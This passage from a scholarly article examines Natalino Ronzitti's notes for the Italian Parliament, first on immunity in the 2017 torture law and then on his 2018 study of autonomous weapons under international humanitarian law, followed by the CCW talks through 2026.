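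He concluded that the Convention against Torture does not override personal immunity, even though it obliges states to extradite suspects or prosecute them. The bill could therefore put Italy in breach of international law. For example, if a foreign court tried a serving president for torture in his absence, Italy might have to extradite him when he visited. The phrase "diplomatic immunity" was also a poor choice, because it literally applied to diplomats, who are seldom accused of torture. He suggested amending the bill or, to avoid delay, passing a motion to guide its interpretation.

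On 9 April 2015 the Chamber replaced "diplomatic immunity" in the article with "immunity from jurisdiction" and added that the rule applied "in compliance with international law". The Senato della Repubblica's *Introduzione del delitto di tortura nell’ordinamento italiano* (2015) prints the old and new versions side by side. Both changes addressed Ronzitti's objections. He had quoted the old wording, so he was working from the text before the vote, but there is no evidence that the deputies read his note in time or acted on it.

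The Senate undid much of this in May 2017, removing the reference to international law and denying the foreigners concerned "any form of immunity". *Introduzione del delitto di tortura nell'ordinamento italiano* (Camera dei deputati, 2017), by the Chamber's research staff, questioned whether an ordinary law could limit immunities that the Constitution protects. The Chamber passed the Senate's text anyway, and it became law in July 2017. The law denies immunity even more broadly than the wording Ronzitti had criticised.

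## The 2018 study on autonomous weapons for the Italian Parliament

*Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome* ("use and development of autonomous weapons") is a twelve-page note dated March 2018, number 81 in the Osservatorio series. It reached a newly elected Parliament. Italians had voted on 4 March, and IAI listed the note among its publications on 17 April.

No source gives Ronzitti's reasons for writing the study. He already knew arms control from his work for the Geneva mission, and in November 2017 he had written note 77 in the same series, on nuclear disarmament. The subject was also topical, since governments held their first formal expert meeting on autonomous weapons that month. The study seems to be his only publication specifically on military AI.

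### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Ronzitti begins with definitions, because he doubts that states can regulate something they have not defined. He compares three:

- The Red Cross definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention.
- The US Department of Defense asks whether a weapon, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.
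- Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, looks at the person's place in the decision. With a human "in the loop", a robot fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself but a supervisor can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it needs no one.

According to Ronzitti, Human Rights Watch treats only the last kind as autonomous. Its 2012 report on the subject also included supervised weapons if the supervision was too limited to matter.

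Some weapons that armed forces already have count as autonomous under one definition but not another. Examples are Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, and Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system.

| Weapon | Red Cross definition | US definition | Human Rights Watch definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | No |
| Mine that explodes on contact | Yes | No, the US directive leaves out mines | No, it does not select a target |
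| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes, as a supervised weapon | Only if supervision is nominal |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes | Yes, as a supervised weapon | Only if supervision is nominal |

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

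Ronzitti himself would exclude all four. Drones have remote pilots, while mines cannot choose their targets and older treaties, including the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines, already regulate them. Phalanx and similar systems were held by 45 countries. On these he follows an article from the US Naval War College, which does not count a weapon as autonomous if a human programs and operates it, even if it finds its own targets once running. The Italian navy's Dardo gun is in the same group. He calls Patriot automatic rather than autonomous, though he admits that nobody has fully worked out the difference.

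His general reason is that existing weapons depend on an operator during use "or at least at the initial stage". This test excludes too much. Someone has to switch on any weapon, so if that counted as human intervention, even the robots that campaigners fear would not be autonomous. The US and Red Cross definitions both concern what a weapon does after activation.

The choice of definition matters because a government that denies such weapons exist can say it is too early to regulate them. Ronzitti reports that Russia, the United States, Britain and France all denied that they exist. The American denial is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own definition, which Phalanx appears to meet. Under the criteria Belgium proposed, a weapon would qualify only if it could not be controlled remotely or deactivated once in operation. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so governments would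 give up very little by banning it. But a ban on everything in the Red Cross definition would take away defences that navies have relied on for decades.

### Distinction and proportionality

Ronzitti places autonomous weapons under humanitarian law's rules on means of combat. Under Additional Protocol I, a state's right to choose its weapons is not unlimited. In his view, an autonomous weapon is lawful only if it can comply with the principles of distinction and proportionality.

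Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Ronzitti thinks this is probably the harder principle to satisfy. The weapon has to tell military targets from civilian ones and be able to break off an attack if an apparent military target turns out to be civilian. He considers this very difficult, "if not impossible", without a human.

According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, and so has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. This judgment is easiest for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. It is harder for a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike, an example the ICRC gives in a *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It is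 harder still for people, because a fighter may surrender or be wounded after the user has activated the weapon.

Ronzitti's conclusion is therefore convincing for a weapon that seeks out and attacks people in a city, but much less so for one that shoots down missiles over the open sea. He did not need to make this distinction because his definition had already excluded ships' guns.

The United States argued that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than other weapons because they can be precise and can self-destruct. Pertile (2026), in *L’uso dell’intelligenza artificiale nei conflitti armati contemporanei*, partly agrees, since a machine feels no fear or anger, which may be an advantage in clear cases. But deciding whether a surrender is genuine takes an understanding of people that machines may lack, and a commander can rarely predict when such a case will come up.

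Ronzitti's account of proportionality is inaccurate. He writes that a belligerent must limit its violence to what it needs to destroy the enemy's resistance, which is closer to the separate idea of military necessity. Under Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack is unlawful if the incidental civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates.

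Suppose an enemy tank is parked beside a block of flats and one small missile would destroy it. The missile uses no more force than necessary, so it passes Ronzitti's test. Under the treaty, the attack may still be illegal if it would probably kill thirty residents and the tank is of little importance. The mistake makes autonomous weapons look easier to use lawfully than they are. Software can estimate the force needed to destroy a tank, and perhaps the number of people nearby, but there is no formula for how many deaths destroying the tank would justify.

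### Legal review and the Martens clause

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether humanitarian law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Ronzitti argues that this legal review must cover every relevant rule, including the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Some lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which would make it binding on states outside the Protocol as well. Ronzitti points out that the United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons anyway, while some states that have ratified it do not.

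A weakness of legal review is that each state examines its own weapons and need not publish the result. France and Germany wanted the reviews to be fully transparent. Machine learning adds another problem, because reviewers cannot know what they are approving if a weapon's behaviour can change after activation or if nobody can explain why it picks a target. The ICRC considers such weapons indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal, a firmer conclusion than any in the 2018 study.

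Ronzitti also considers what would protect people if states never agreed on specific rules. The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, keeps people under the protection of the principles of international law in cases that treaties do not cover. These principles derive from custom, "the laws of humanity" and the "public conscience". He thinks the clause is too general to fill the gap. He is probably right, since an engineer cannot work out from the public conscience how long a weapon may operate without supervision. Human Rights Watch relied on the clause later in 2018, but as a reason for states to adopt a new treaty.

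### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Ronzitti finds state responsibility straightforward. A state that uses an autonomous weapon unlawfully has to make reparation, including compensation. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign because a court has to convict a particular person. He asks whether that person should be the manufacturer, someone who planned the weapon's use, the programmer or the operator who pressed the button, and leaves the question open.

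An autonomous weapon might hit an ambulance because its software misidentifies the vehicle as an armoured car. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, but the operator may have had good reason to trust the weapon, and the programmer may have left the company years earlier without foreseeing the error.

Pertile says that the machine can never be responsible. Responsibility stays with the state and, under the conditions the law sets, with the individuals who designed, authorised or used the system or failed to supervise it. But the important choices range from selecting data to deciding to rely on the system in a particular battle, so it may be very hard to prove who knew what. This problem remains unsolved eight years after Ronzitti's study, although it is now better described.

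### Ronzitti's advice

Ronzitti wanted states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The rules would form its sixth protocol. Experts discussed the subject at informal CCW meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a group of governmental experts, who represent their states. At its first meeting, the group agreed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that regulation should not hold back civilian research, but it did not agree on a definition.

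The study has several errors in its account of these talks. Ronzitti places them in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body with about half as many members as the CCW. Davison and Sverre's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons* correctly places the start of the process in the CCW in 2013. Italy's mission to the Conference also represents the country at CCW meetings, which may be why he confused the two. He dates the governmental experts' first meeting to 15–17 November 2017, although it began on the 13th. He also says that Bolivia submitted the Non-Aligned Movement's paper, but the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela did. He first correctly identifies the ban on blinding lasers as Protocol IV, but calls it Protocol V in his conclusion.

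The study makes a more important slip about how negotiations begin. Ronzitti writes that a state can propose a conference on a new protocol with the agreement of at least 18 parties, but Article 8 of the CCW requires a majority of the parties, and that majority must include at least 18. With today's 128 parties, a proposal needs the agreement of 65.

His main argument for the CCW is that it includes the states with the most advanced weapons. He thinks a protocol would have little effect if those states did not ratify it. He therefore advises against a separate conference like the one that produced the treaty on cluster munitions.

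Ronzitti does not say whether states should ban autonomous weapons or only regulate their use, but he suggests the blinding-laser protocol as a possible model, since it leaves most military lasers legal. He summarizes it as banning only lasers whose sole purpose is to blind permanently, but the protocol itself also bans those for which this is one of several combat functions.

Ronzitti also wanted industry to help shape national policy so that the debate on weapons would not obstruct civilian robotics, a field in which Italy is strong. His concern is reasonable, because the same software may guide a delivery robot or a weapon. But companies that sell to armed forces have an interest in weak rules. A ban that depends on purpose, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, is one way to deal with the overlap between civilian and military uses.

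Ronzitti is more direct in criticising Italy than in the rest of the study. Italian experts had attended the informal meetings, but none sat on the panels at the 2017 governmental meeting, and Italy submitted no working paper. Italy said that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, supported "meaningful human control" and considered a complete ban premature. Ronzitti called for a national doctrine, drawn up with experts from the defence ministry and the other ministries concerned.

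He suggested that Parliament could push the government by building on a motion from Maria Chiara Carrozza, a robotics professor and former education minister. According to him, the Chamber of Deputies approved the motion on 6 December 2017, and it sought an international moratorium on developing autonomous weapons and a ban on developing and selling them in Italy. Deputies often amend a motion at the government's request before they pass it, so the final text may not have kept both demands. A motion is also a political instruction to the government, not a law. Carrozza's motion is an odd precedent for him to recommend, since a national ban on development might affect the civilian research he wanted to protect.

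### The case for a ban

Campaigners wanted much more than this in 2018. Seven organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch said that a workable definition already existed, that current law was inadequate, and that a sixth protocol should ban the development and deployment of autonomous weapons. They argue on moral grounds that a machine should not decide whether a person dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Ronzitti agrees that the ethical side deserves attention but says little more about it.

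They also wanted a ban before armed forces came to depend on the technology. The ICRC, which does not seek a total ban, makes a similar point about timing in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the success of the blinding-laser protocol. That success may be hard to repeat, because blinding lasers had one narrow use and hardly any army had them, whereas autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon.

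Some campaigners were ready to leave the CCW if it could not produce a treaty. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, written after seven years of talks, urged states to begin negotiating within the CCW or to start independently. The group, named after the rule on legal review, cited a report by UN investigators of weapons in Libya that were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The report made it harder to maintain that autonomous weapons did not exist.

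States have negotiated outside the CCW for this reason before. In 1996 its parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and they adopted one in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW parties failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and states adopted that treaty in 2008.

Ronzitti was right about which states would stay out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. But the treaties had a considerable effect. Members of the mine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties worldwide fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, although the end of several wars also helped. Italy, once a leading exporter of mines, banned their production in 1997. Although the United States is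 outside the cluster-munition treaty, its last manufacturer of the weapons stopped making them in 2016, partly because the political climate had made sales difficult.

The record since then is worse. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, both sides have fired cluster munitions, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. A treaty without the major powers can change what many states do, but it is weakest where governments expect a war. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than one on mines, because an inspector can count mines in a warehouse but may not be able to tell from the outside what a drone's software allows it to do.

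### What happened after 2018

Ronzitti declined to predict the outcome of the CCW talks, saying that they might go on for years or lead to a negotiation. They did go on for years, and by August 2026 the expert group had a draft that the ICRC considered a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Brazil and six other states proposed to start negotiations at the review conference that November, and most parties supported a plan for a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written for a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that both countries weakened the text and that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks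 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Ronzitti had recommended the CCW because the leading military powers belong to it, but he gave little weight to the veto that each of them has under consensus. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW.

The Red Cross position of 2026 is closer to the laser model that Ronzitti suggested than to a total ban. The ICRC wants a protocol that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the targets, location and duration of use for the rest. Italy has moved in the same direction. By 2024 it had joined France, Germany and several other European states in supporting a combination of prohibitions and restrictions. In 2025 its foreign ministry helped to fund a report on military AI, though it did not adopt the report's views. In the report, Battistelli, Tamburrini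 and colleagues (2025) warned that human control can become merely symbolic even when a person formally supervises the system. But Italy was not one of the seven states, including fellow EU members Belgium and Ireland, that proposed negotiations in November 2026. It also does not appear to have published the national doctrine on autonomous weapons that Ronzitti called for.
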